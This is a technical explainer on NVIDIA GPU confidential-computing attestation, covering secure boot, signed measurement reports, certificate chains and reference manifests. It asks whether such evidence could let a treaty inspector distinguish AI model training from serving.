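# GPU confidential computing attestation and what it reveals about a running workload

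## Confidential GPUs and the question of training or serving

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many small calculations at once, and today's large AI models run on thousands of them in data centers. NVIDIA is the leading maker, and its recent generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300), and now Rubin. All three have a confidential mode, called CC mode, which prevents whoever operates the machine from reading the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the machine's main processor, the CPU.

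A GPU in this mode can also return a signed list of its firmware and settings, called the GPU report, which someone can check remotely. NVIDIA designed the report for people who rent computers, but an outsider might try to use it to find out whether the GPU is training an AI model or only serving one.

### Training and serving

A neural network model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training changes the weights. The GPU runs a batch of examples through the model, compares the output with the desired one, works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a smaller set of examples, is also training. Serving means running a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights.

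Training and serving load a GPU differently. Training needs much more memory than the weights alone take up, because the GPU also holds an adjustment for each weight, usually some running averages of earlier adjustments, and the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. A large training job spreads over many GPUs, which must combine their adjustments at every step, so heavy, regular traffic runs between them. Serving has no backward pass. A language model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The GPU fetches the weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. The load also rises and falls with user requests.

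Training and serving a model don't require different chips. In *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, NVIDIA presents the Rubin GPU as a single product for both. The company rates it at 35 petaflops (million billion operations per second) for training and 50 for inference, which means running a model, in its 4-bit number format.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving, because both involve generation, which means running a model to produce output. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring program grades them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A GPU that is generating text may therefore be serving users or training a model.

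A regulator or treaty inspector might want to tell training from serving because a limit on building more capable models would restrict training but let companies keep serving the models they already have.

### What confidential computing is for

Confidential computing grew out of the problem of protecting a company's data on rented computers that belong to someone else. The owner usually runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine on it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor has to work on data in readable form, and the owner could read it then.

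Confidential computing closes this gap and gives the tenant proof that it is closed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says the host must be unable to read or alter the code and data in the tenant's virtual machine, and a device clipped between the chips must not leak them. The paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. It also excludes denial of service, since an owner can always cut the power.

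In AI, the valuable secret is often the model itself. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes distrust among three parties. The model's owner fears that the machine's operator will copy the weights, the operator fears that the tenant's software is malicious, and the people whose data the model processes have reason to distrust both. The design protects the tenant from the operator, but neither the list of parties nor the design includes a role for an inspector who wants to know what the tenant is doing.

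### The confidential VM, and why the GPU needs one

The basic unit of protection is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU keeps the encryption keys where the hypervisor cannot access them and destroys them when the VM shuts down.

Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires a CPU that can host a confidential VM, because the GPU depends on software running on the CPU. A program there prepares the data and decides which calculations come next, and the kernel driver, NVIDIA's software inside the operating system, passes the work to the GPU. If the host could read the memory in which that program and driver run, it could read everything before the GPU received it, and protecting the GPU would be pointless.

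Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the confidential VM connects to the GPU. When the VM starts, its driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can overhear. The CPU blocks devices from the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks it and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results go back the same way.

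The cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, adds a tag to each message so that any alteration can be detected. Both ends also count the messages, so resending a recorded message causes an error. With a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, Blackwell can also encrypt the link directly in hardware, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary.

### Attestation, with a small example

The machine's owner tells the tenant that confidential mode is on, but the tenant does not want to have to rely on the owner's word.

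Suppose a hospital rents a GPU and will send its patient records only if the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA has published. The check uses hashes, measurements, signatures and nonces. A hash is a short string computed from a file by a formula. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anybody with the matching public key can check. A nonce is a new random number that the checking party picks for each check.

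1. The hospital picks a nonce, say 58213, and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU has already measured its firmware and obtained, say, 9c4e (real hashes are much longer). It puts 58213 and 9c4e into one message and signs it.
3. The hospital checks the signature, checks that the nonce is 58213, and compares 9c4e with the value that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware version.
4. Everything matches, so the hospital sends the key that unlocks the records.

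Suppose the owner has installed altered firmware that copies the records. The measurement is then 1b07, and the owner cannot change it to 9c4e without invalidating the signature. The owner also cannot replay a report from the unaltered firmware made last week, because it would contain last week's nonce.

This exchange is called attestation. It uses a signature rooted in a private hardware key to prove to a remote party which hardware and software are present. Here the remote party, or verifier, is the hospital, which checks the report against expected values. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses the key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host.

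Few tenants do the comparison manually. NVIDIA's license terms for confidential computing (2026) list three services that help. One publishes the known-good states of NVIDIA's firmware and drivers as reference manifests. Another reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, receives a device's evidence, makes the comparison and returns a signed pass or fail result.

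Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, before the workload receives any secrets, although NVIDIA (2025), in its August driver release notes, recommends repeating it regularly. The driver does not strictly require attestation. In full confidential mode, it refuses all work until the GPU is marked as ready, which the attestation software can do, but according to the same notes, users can also do this by hand.

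### The modes

Confidential mode has several variants, which differ mainly in how many GPUs one confidential VM can use and whether the links between GPUs are encrypted. PCIe is the standard connection between CPU and GPU. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster direct link between GPUs, and NVSwitch is the chip that joins many such links. HGX is NVIDIA's eight-GPU server platform.

| Mode | GPUs covered | What it encrypts | Supported since |
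|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU mode, Hopper | One per confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | Early access July 2023; general release February 2024 (driver r550) |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | All eight in an HGX machine, with four NVSwitch chips, in one confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic; NVLink stays unencrypted | 2025 (driver r570) |
| Single-GPU mode, Blackwell B200 | One per confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic | August 2025 (driver r580) |
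| Multi-GPU mode, Blackwell | Up to eight in one confidential VM | CPU–GPU traffic and NVLink | Driver 590; one cloud company reported production use in March 2026 |
| Developer mode, Hopper and Blackwell | One on Hopper | The same paths as full mode, but with performance counters open; attestation fails | February 2024 on the H100, with basic tools |
| Rack-scale mode, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 CPUs | NVIDIA describes one protected domain across GPUs, CPUs and the links between them | Announced with the Rubin platform |

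The Hopper single-GPU mode left early access with the release that NVIDIA (2024) documented in February of that year. The largest models need more than one GPU, and on Hopper, Protected PCIe met that need. NVIDIA says in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* that it removed NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance. The tenant gets all eight GPUs at close to full speed, but data crosses the links between them unencrypted.

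Blackwell removes that compromise because its NVLink hardware encrypts and decrypts at nearly full link speed. It is less clear than the table suggests when this began to work. The August 2025 white paper describes encrypted NVLink across eight Blackwell GPUs as a supported mode, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list a temporary limit of one GPU per confidential VM. The release notes are the better guide to what customers could run. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a reply promised the feature for an upcoming release, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption under the 590 driver.

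Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in its own press release on 3 March that it had such machines in production. NVIDIA has since listed the B200, in both single-GPU and multi-GPU form, in the official *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture, a package for running confidential workloads on shared clusters. In multi-GPU use, all the GPUs of a machine must go to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security* lists the eight-GPU mode with NVLink encryption for the B300 as well.

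Developer mode is for measuring how fast code runs. The GPU has hardware counters for this, but full confidential mode switches them off because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. Developer mode keeps all the encryption and turns the counters back on. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, so a tenant cannot mistake it for a fully protected one.

The rack-scale mode is the newest and the least documented. NVIDIA's current product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that works as one large computer, as a single security domain. Earlier Blackwell racks could not offer this mode because they use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, which does not support confidential computing. Its successor, Vera, does. The product page lists Rubin as a supported platform, but the 1.0.0 release notes for Confidential Containers list nothing newer than Blackwell.

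NVIDIA has also begun to offer confidential computing without a cloud company's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that the company launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October for developers of frontier models who run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. The AI lab operates and verifies the environment itself and does not have to trust the owner of the building and machines. This is a deployment option, so the table does not list it separately, but it matters to an inspector because the lab under inspection controls the software and checks the evidence.

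### Three views

There are three views on whether GPU confidential computing can show if a job is training a model or serving one. The first is that the GPU report doesn't show this, because a GPU with the same firmware and settings can do either. The second is that a verifier can find out by attesting the whole software stack, because the CPU quote (the CPU's signed statement of a confidential VM's measurements) and other signed evidence can together identify the program that gives the GPU its work. The third is that confidential mode leaves an inspector worse off, because it hides performance counters and other signs of activity that would answer the question better than any list of software.

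## What a GPU attestation report contains and how it is checked

All three views depend on what the GPU signs, which NVIDIA has explained only in scattered talks, patents, manuals and forum replies. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), by a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University, is the fullest public account. The team combined these sources and modified the open-source kernel driver to observe an H100 starting and running in confidential mode. Much of the system is closed, and they identify which of their conclusions are guesses.

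### Secure boot

The GPU has thousands of cores that do the arithmetic and several small processors that manage the GPU. These small processors start in a fixed order, and each one checks the next one's firmware before that firmware runs. Anyone with access to the machine can write new firmware to the board, but these checks stop the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA has not signed.

The order below combines Gu and colleagues' work with a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*.

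1. Some boards have a separate security chip, the external root of trust, which starts before the GPU does. It controls the flash memory on the board and checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP starts from read-only code inside the GPU, which checks the same firmware a second time.
3. The kernel driver sends the FSP the address of a small program, the first mutable code, with the program's hash and signature. The FSP checks these and starts the program on another processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP).
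4. The small program checks and loads the GSP's main firmware, which manages the GPU from then on.
5. The GSP checks and starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts and verifies commands in confidential mode. This happens out of sight inside the GPU, and Gu and colleagues assume that it works like the earlier steps.

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the same route from the FSP to the GSP's main firmware, for both Hopper and Blackwell. According to this page, SEC2 takes no part in that route. This most likely means only that SEC2 no longer runs the program that loads the GSP firmware, as it did on the older Ampere GPUs. SEC2 can still start afterward.

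NVIDIA ships both GSP programs with the driver. The small one is included in the driver's source code as a prebuilt binary, and the main firmware is a separate file in a system directory.

Confidential mode is a stored setting. The Linux documentation lists it among the "knobs" that software can read and change through the FSP. Each knob has one value for the current boot and another for the next. The machine's owner can turn confidential mode off, but the change takes effect only after a reset. While the mode is on, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers.

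Secure boot establishes that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, and the GPU's owner can choose its settings. The tenant needs attestation to find out which signed firmware is running and how the GPU is configured.

### The signing key

During boot, the GPU derives an attestation key pair, which it uses to sign reports instead of the identity key that NVIDIA fused into it. Gu and colleagues describe how the GSP starts from its own read-only code, loads and authenticates the first mutable code, and measures certain security fuses that NVIDIA set at manufacture. The GPU then derives the attestation key from these measurements.

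This resembles DICE, an industry standard for giving devices an identity that depends on their firmware. In simplified form, let *k* be a secret fused into the chip and *m* the measurement of the firmware that is about to run. The chip computes

*s* = F(*k*, *m*)

where F is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from *s* to *k*. The chip uses *s* as the seed for generating the key pair. The same chip with the same firmware always arrives at the same pair. If one bit of the firmware changes, then *m*, *s* and the key pair all change. Another chip running identical firmware has a different *k* and so a different pair.

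In the hospital example, the GPU's measurement was 9c4e with NVIDIA's firmware and 1b07 with the altered firmware. Under this scheme, the altered firmware would get its own signing key and could not compute the key for 9c4e. Secure boot should stop altered firmware anyway, so the scheme matters more for old versions that NVIDIA did sign. An attacker who extracts a signing key by exploiting an old version cannot use it to sign reports for the corrected version.

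The GPU then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. This one includes a firmware identifier. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results its verification tools return, includes a check that this identifier matches the report.

### The session between driver and GPU

Before the GSP's main firmware starts, the kernel driver and the GPU agree on a session key using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for identifying devices and exchanging keys. The driver sends requests and the GSP answers them. Both sides then derive separate keys from the shared key for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues count six keys for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight engines that copy data in and out of an H100's memory. Each engine has four keys, one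 per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel.

One end of this session is in the kernel driver, so whoever controls the driver can get at the keys.

### The nonce and the signed report

The verifier may be a program inside the confidential VM or a remote service. It picks a nonce and passes it to the kernel driver, which puts it into an SPDM request for measurements. According to the forum reply on boot order, one isolated part of the GSP's software assembles the response and another part signs it. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA patents in which SEC2 does this work and an NVIDIA talk in which the FSP does it. They point out that the difference does not matter to the user and that all these processors are inside the GPU.

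The report is the GPU's response, a standard SPDM 1.1 measurements message that NVIDIA's open-source verifier checks directly. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the message contains 64 records and one further block of data, which identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. Each record contains a measurement format field, a size field, and a 48-byte hash, so the 64 hashes take up about three kilobytes.

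The GPU keeps its measurements in registers that software can extend, according to the same forum reply. Software extends a register by replacing its value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement joined together. Firmware that runs later can add measurements but cannot remove the effect of earlier ones.

### The certificate chain and revocation

A valid signature does not show that a report is genuine if anybody could have made the key, so the verifier follows a chain of five certificates, each signed with the key of the one above it, up to NVIDIA's root certificate.

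| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key that checks the report |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular GPU as genuine |
| Provisioner | Kernel driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device identities |
| Model | Kernel driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Kernel driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | Signs itself and anchors the chain |

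The verifier replaces the root certificate supplied by the driver with its own copy of NVIDIA's root, because the driver might be compromised. A hostile driver could supply a false root and a complete set of false certificates below it, and every signature in that chain would be valid. The verifier would detect this because the false chain would not connect to NVIDIA's root.

A signature made with a stolen key still verifies, so the verifier also checks each certificate with NVIDIA's revocation service through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). These requests include their own nonce so that an attacker cannot replay a response from before a revocation. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, in which case its tools return a warning.

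A valid certificate chain confirms that a particular genuine NVIDIA GPU signed the report. The verifier must still check that the measurements match the expected values.

### Comparison with the reference manifests

NVIDIA publishes a separate reference manifest for each driver version and each VBIOS version. The verifier reads the two versions from the report's extra block and downloads the matching manifests. For example, the manifest for driver version 535.104.05 on the Hopper chip is named NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, according to the IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api*.

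NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows a shortened driver manifest for a Blackwell chip and driver 590.16. Each entry has a number, a generic name, a hash size, one or more allowed values, and a flag that marks it as active or inactive. The two entries in the sample are inactive and have zeros in place of a hash. NVIDIA signs the whole file, and the verifier checks that signature through a separate certificate chain, using its own copy of the root certificate.

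The verifier then joins the two manifests into one list and compares it with the report, record by record. No record number may be active in both manifests, and NVIDIA's tools check for this. If a record matches none of its allowed values, the GPU fails. It also fails if no manifest exists for its versions, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives unsupported driver and VBIOS versions as a likely cause.

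A user can run these checks on a local machine, but the verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still relies on the company's manifest and revocation services. NVIDIA supplies both the measured firmware and the list of acceptable measurements. A passing report means the GPU is in a state NVIDIA approved, and the user has to trust NVIDIA's judgment about what that firmware does.

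### Letting the GPU accept work

After the GPU passes verification, NVIDIA's verifier can mark it as ready for work, but only if the verifier runs with full administrator rights inside the VM. The ready state keeps a tenant from accidentally sending data to an unchecked GPU. Outsiders can't use it as evidence because NVIDIA's tools don't include it in the claims they return.

### What the 64 records mean

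NVIDIA names the entries in its GPU manifests Measurement_0, Measurement_1 and so on, so a reader can't tell from the names which records cover firmware, fuses or settings. NVIDIA is more open about its network cards. A table in its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-8 card's record 1 as the version of the firmware configuration, record 2 as a hash of the updatable firmware and record 3 as a hash of the platform configuration.

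For the GPU, the public can sort the report's contents only roughly.

| Part of the report | Public meaning |
|---|---|
| Nonce and signature | Fully known |
| Extra block | Identifies the driver and VBIOS versions |
| Records active in the VBIOS manifest | Known as a group: expected values for that VBIOS version |
| Records active in the driver manifest | Known as a group: expected values for that driver version, including the firmware it loads |
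| Records inactive in both manifests | Unknown; they have no expected value |

An NVIDIA advisory covers Hopper GPUs on which technicians had repaired faulty memory. The repair permanently switches off a memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate, so healthy GPUs failed attestation. The advisory does not give the number of the affected measurement record, but it lists the affected versions by the names of their driver manifests, which suggests that at least one fuse-dependent record belongs to the driver group.

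Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* once listed a known issue in which GPU attestation could fail with a mismatch at record 9. Google said it was working with NVIDIA on a fix. A customer could not tell from the record number alone whether the mismatch came from a setting, a fuse or altered firmware.

### Reading the result of one check

In *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user posted part of a verifier's log for an H100 with driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.74.00.1a. In the log, the certificate chain, revocation and nonce checks pass in that order.

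Suppose this GPU passed every other check and NVIDIA's verification service returned the result in the current format, version 3 of its claims. The service would send an overall result and a separate set of claims for each GPU. The overall result includes a hash of the detailed claims, so swapping them afterward would cause a mismatch. The table gives the most useful claims. The two version numbers come from the log, and the other values are those of a healthy GPU.

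| Claim | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version | 535.104.05 | The driver release whose manifest the verifier used |
| x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | 96.00.74.00.1a | The version of the start-up firmware on the board |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified | true | The GPU's attestation key signed this report, and nobody has altered it since |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match | true | The GPU made the report after the verifier chose the nonce |
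| measres | success | The measurements match the values NVIDIA published for these versions |
| secboot | true | Secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | disabled | The GPU's debug facilities are off |
| hwmodel and ueid | A model name and an identifier | Which kind of GPU this is, and which individual one |
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | true | The attestation as a whole succeeded |

No claim in the list shows whether confidential mode is on. "dbgstat: disabled" does not establish this, since NVIDIA defines that claim only by the debug facilities. Gu and colleagues write that the report includes the current security settings, so the mode may be in one of the unlabeled records, where a mismatch would cause a failure. That would be consistent with a GPU in developer mode failing attestation.

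The version numbers can at least rule out some modes. Protected PCIe, the mode that gives all eight Hopper GPUs to one VM, needs driver 570 and VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01 or later. The GPU in the example doesn't meet these requirements, so it cannot have been using that mode. A verifier can learn the mode directly only from software inside the confidential VM, and would then need a reason to trust that software.

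### What "driver measurement" means

A successful comparison with the driver manifest does not prove that NVIDIA's driver is running unmodified, although NVIDIA's term "driver measurement" may suggest that it does.

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reported that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, the main part of the driver, for an unrelated investigation. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly."

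NVIDIA's documentation of its open-source verifier is consistent with the reply. The verifier has one module that fetches the report and certificates, one that reads the manifest, and others that check the signatures and compare the values. Every measured value it compares comes from the GPU's report, and the documentation describes no step in which the verifier hashes a driver file on the CPU side. NVIDIA's general overview likewise describes attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and the firmware is authentic.

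The modified module passed because the GPU still received the same firmware at boot and measured the same hashes. The driver carries the GSP's small program as a prebuilt binary and loads the main firmware from a separate file, so recompiling the module changes neither. If the user had also changed the firmware, NVIDIA's signature would no longer have matched and the GPU would not have started it.

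A driver measurement therefore covers what the GPU holds for a given driver release, mainly the firmware that the driver loaded. The direct evidence for this is limited to one accidental test and one forum reply, but the documentation and the way the firmware reaches the GPU both support it. Similarly, the driver version in the claims shows that the GPU's firmware matches release 535.104.05, but the module that loaded the firmware could be a modified version of the one in that release.

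A modified copy of the driver has access to the session keys and handles the requests that go to the GPU's management firmware. Gu and colleagues ran a modified driver on an H100 in confidential mode and used it to record commands, memory transfers and the use of keys. The GPU worked normally with the altered driver, but the experiments do not by themselves show that attestation passes. A tenant who installs the driver personally faces little risk from this, but an inspector faces more because the company under inspection chooses the driver. The inspector would have to measure the driver through the CPU.

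### Whether a second report would differ

Suppose a company trains a model on a GPU on Monday and serves it from the same GPU on Tuesday, and a verifier requests a report each day. Tuesday's report would have a new nonce and therefore a new signature. Its measurements should match Monday's if nobody has changed the firmware, fuses or settings in between.

The active records very likely don't change with the customer's program, because NVIDIA publishes manifests of the allowed values for each version in advance, without knowing what any customer will run. If an active record did change with the program, it would stop matching the manifest and the GPU would fail attestation. NVIDIA uses the phrase "runtime measurements" for the values that a GPU returns when queried, as opposed to the expected values in the manifest.

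Programs also reach the GPU by a different route from its firmware. A program written with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs, passes through the bounce buffer, like the tenant's data. Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of this route because the CUDA driver is closed-source, but they describe no step that measures the program and adds the result to the report.

The inactive records leave a small gap in this argument because they have no expected values, so a change in one would not cause a failure. Somebody with a confidential GPU could check whether these records change by taking reports before, during and after a training job and comparing all 64 records.

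If two reports differ, the likely cause is maintenance, such as a driver upgrade, a VBIOS update or a memory repair, each of which can change the measurements. A company might happen to upgrade its driver when it switches from training to serving, but the verifier would see the same change if the company upgraded in the middle of a training run.

### Blackwell and the NVLink switches

Attestation on Blackwell works in much the same way. NVIDIA uses the same manifest format for both generations, and the Linux documentation describes the same boot sequence for both. However, Blackwell needs its own drivers, such as release 575, which have their own manifests. Parts of NVIDIA's documentation are out of date. According to its list of claims, the architecture check passes if the GPU is an Ampere or a Hopper, which taken literally would make every Blackwell fail.

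A larger change is coming in how the CPU and GPU connect. Blackwell has the hardware to encrypt the link directly, but Gu and colleagues note that under driver 590 both generations still send data through bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. With full support, the host would start the attestation, and a trusted component on the CPU side would check the GPU's identity and measurements, then pass the evidence to the confidential VM. The VM would decide whether to let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly. The evidence would still consist of SPDM measurements and reference manifests, so it would reveal no more about the job than it does now.

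The NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs are separate devices with their own firmware, and a GPU's report does not cover them. NVIDIA publishes separate manifests for them. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* describes an independent tool that collects evidence from the GPUs through one NVIDIA library and from the switches through another. Checking the switches matters most on Hopper, where data crosses them unencrypted when one VM uses all eight GPUs. A complete check of such a machine needs evidence from all eight GPUs and four switches.

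Version 3 of the claims adds an optional list of the connections between a GPU and its switches. A verifier can use the list to check that the GPUs are connected to the switches it attested. The list does not include the amount of data passing between the devices, which would help to identify a large training job.

NVIDIA has since extended SPDM attestation to the NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA describes its purpose as verifying that a device is correctly configured and has the expected software or firmware, which is also the purpose of the GPU's report.

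## The view that the GPU report cannot tell training from serving

Two servers can have the same eight GPUs, VBIOS and driver while one runs a training program written with PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and the other runs vLLM, a program for serving language models. The GPU report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the GPU's firmware, which are identical on both servers. The servers differ in their containers (a container packages a program with the libraries it needs), their CUDA libraries, the programs on their GPUs, the model weights in memory and the processes in the operating system, none of which the report covers.

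### One set of firmware for both jobs

According to the *Introduction* to its manifest service, NVIDIA generates the expected measurements as part of each driver and VBIOS build, before any customer runs a job with them. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which GPUs, VBIOS versions, drivers and confidential modes work together, and customers look up the same combinations for training and serving.

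The software that differs between training and serving ships separately from the firmware. NVIDIA releases a new vLLM container every month, and a customer can replace it with a training container without changing the firmware. This is also true in confidential mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the IBM and Ohio State team, notes that users can run their existing applications in this mode without modifying them.

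According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's SEC2 processor can verify signed commands before the GPU executes them. It does this with a key that the GPU shares with the confidential VM, so any signed command that came from the VM and was not altered on the way will pass, whether it is for training or serving.

In August 2026, a developer asked on NVIDIA's forum whether the report can identify the process, container or model that was running inside a confidential GPU at a given time. The thread, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, had no replies by 20 August. Version 3 of the claims list for NVIDIA's current tools has 31 claims for each GPU, and none of them identifies a process, a container, an AI model or a CUDA library.

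### The argument as a likelihood ratio

A field does not have to name the job to be evidence about it. If training nodes used a certain driver version more often than serving nodes did, seeing that version would make training more likely. The test is whether the field is more probable under one kind of job than under the other:

odds after = odds before × P(*E* | training) / P(*E* | serving)

Here *E* is what the inspector sees, P(*E* | training) is the probability of seeing it if the node is training, and the odds are for training against serving. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favors training, a ratio below 1 favors serving, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

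Suppose an inspector knows that one of the two servers above is training and the other is serving, but not which is which. The inspector picks one at random, so the probability that it is training is 50%, and requests a GPU report. Suppose also that, whichever job they are running, servers like these return a passing report with these version numbers 98% of the time and fail the other 2% because of a network fault or an expired certificate. A passing report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, so the probability of training is still 50%.

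This result holds for any starting odds. If the inspector had already concluded from the server's electricity use that training was four times as likely as serving, the report would leave the probability of training at 80%. Requesting a hundred reports doesn't help either, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying them together still gives 1.

A field that appeared on 60% of training nodes and 20% of serving nodes would have a likelihood ratio of 3, so finding it would raise the probability of training from 50% to 75%.

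The ratio is exactly 1 for two identical servers only if the report's inactive records don't vary with the job. The larger question is whether the servers are identical, because companies that train models and companies that serve them may buy different machines or configure them differently, and some of those differences appear in attestation evidence.

### Testing the fields for weak signals

The table covers five things an inspector might hope to use. The strengths are judgments based on how the hardware works, because measuring them would require a survey of real nodes. "Operator" means the company that runs both the node and the job.

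| Field | Which way it could point | Strength for an ordinary customer | Does the operator choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Chips with less computing power or no NVLink: toward serving. Top data center chips: neither way | Moderate for the lesser chips, almost none for the others | Yes, but changing it means buying other chips |
| Driver branch | No consistent direction | Almost none | Yes, at any time |
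| Confidential or developer mode | Confidential: away from training across many nodes. Developer: toward performance testing of either kind | Weak for confidential, none for developer | Yes, at the next reset |
| GPUs and switches attested together | One GPU: toward serving or small-scale training. Eight: slightly toward training | Moderate for one, weak for eight | Yes, by dividing up the machine and choosing which reports to hand over |
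| Time since reset | No consistent direction | Almost none, and the report does not contain it | Yes, at any time |

**GPU model.** A few chips suit serving better than training. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the H20 among the Hopper chips that support confidential mode. NVIDIA designed the H20 for sale to China under US export limits. It has far less computing power than an H100, but its fast memory suits generating answers token by token. The same notes add the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has no NVLink. A company with a choice would not normally train a large model on either chip, though it could fine-tune a small one. It is hard to infer the job from an H100 or a B200, because companies buy these chips for both.

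A driver branch is a series of releases that share a leading number, such as 580. NVIDIA's notes for one release in that branch list the B200, the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, so the branch reveals little even about the hardware. It does limit the CUDA version. Outside confidential mode, a feature called forward compatibility lets programs built with a newer CUDA toolkit run on an older driver, but the August 2025 notes list it as unsupported in confidential mode. An inspector who sees driver 535 can therefore infer that the node is probably not running software built for CUDA 13, which NVIDIA paired with driver 580.

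The driver version could rule out a particular version of a program, but both training and serving software exist for each recent CUDA version. The operator's upgrade habits are no better a guide, because a company may avoid upgrading in the middle of a long training run or keep a whole serving fleet on an old driver for its stability.

The attestation claims do not include the GPU's mode. A pass does not show that the GPU is in confidential mode, because NVIDIA's newer attestation toolkit also works on GPUs outside that mode. A pass does rule out developer mode, but this does not help distinguish training from serving, because engineers use developer mode for both kinds of code.

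Full confidential mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between network cards and GPU memory. If the inspector learns from other evidence that the mode is on, that is therefore slight evidence against training across many nodes. It is not evidence if the inspector only ever receives reports from confidential GPUs, because every node in the sample then has the mode on, whatever its job.

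Google Cloud's format for NVIDIA evidence has separate types for a single GPU, Protected PCIe, and several GPUs in one VM, so the evidence type roughly indicates the size of the machine.

Memory explains why this matters. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its adjustment, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. An H100 with 80 gigabytes can therefore hold a training job for about

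80 billion bytes / 16 bytes per weight = 5 billion weights

before leaving any room for intermediate results. Serving with two bytes per weight needs room only for the weights and some working memory, so the same chip can hold a model approaching 40 billion weights. A single GPU therefore points toward serving, or toward training something small. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added weights and fit larger models into the same space.

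Eight GPUs are weaker evidence of training, because serving a large model also takes several GPUs. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of one H100.

The count is also only a minimum. Each GPU signs its own report, which doesn't list the other machines working on the same job. Since the August 2025 release, an operator has been able to run several confidential VMs on one Hopper node, each with its own GPU. Eight such VMs could train one model together over an ordinary network, although more slowly than over NVLink.

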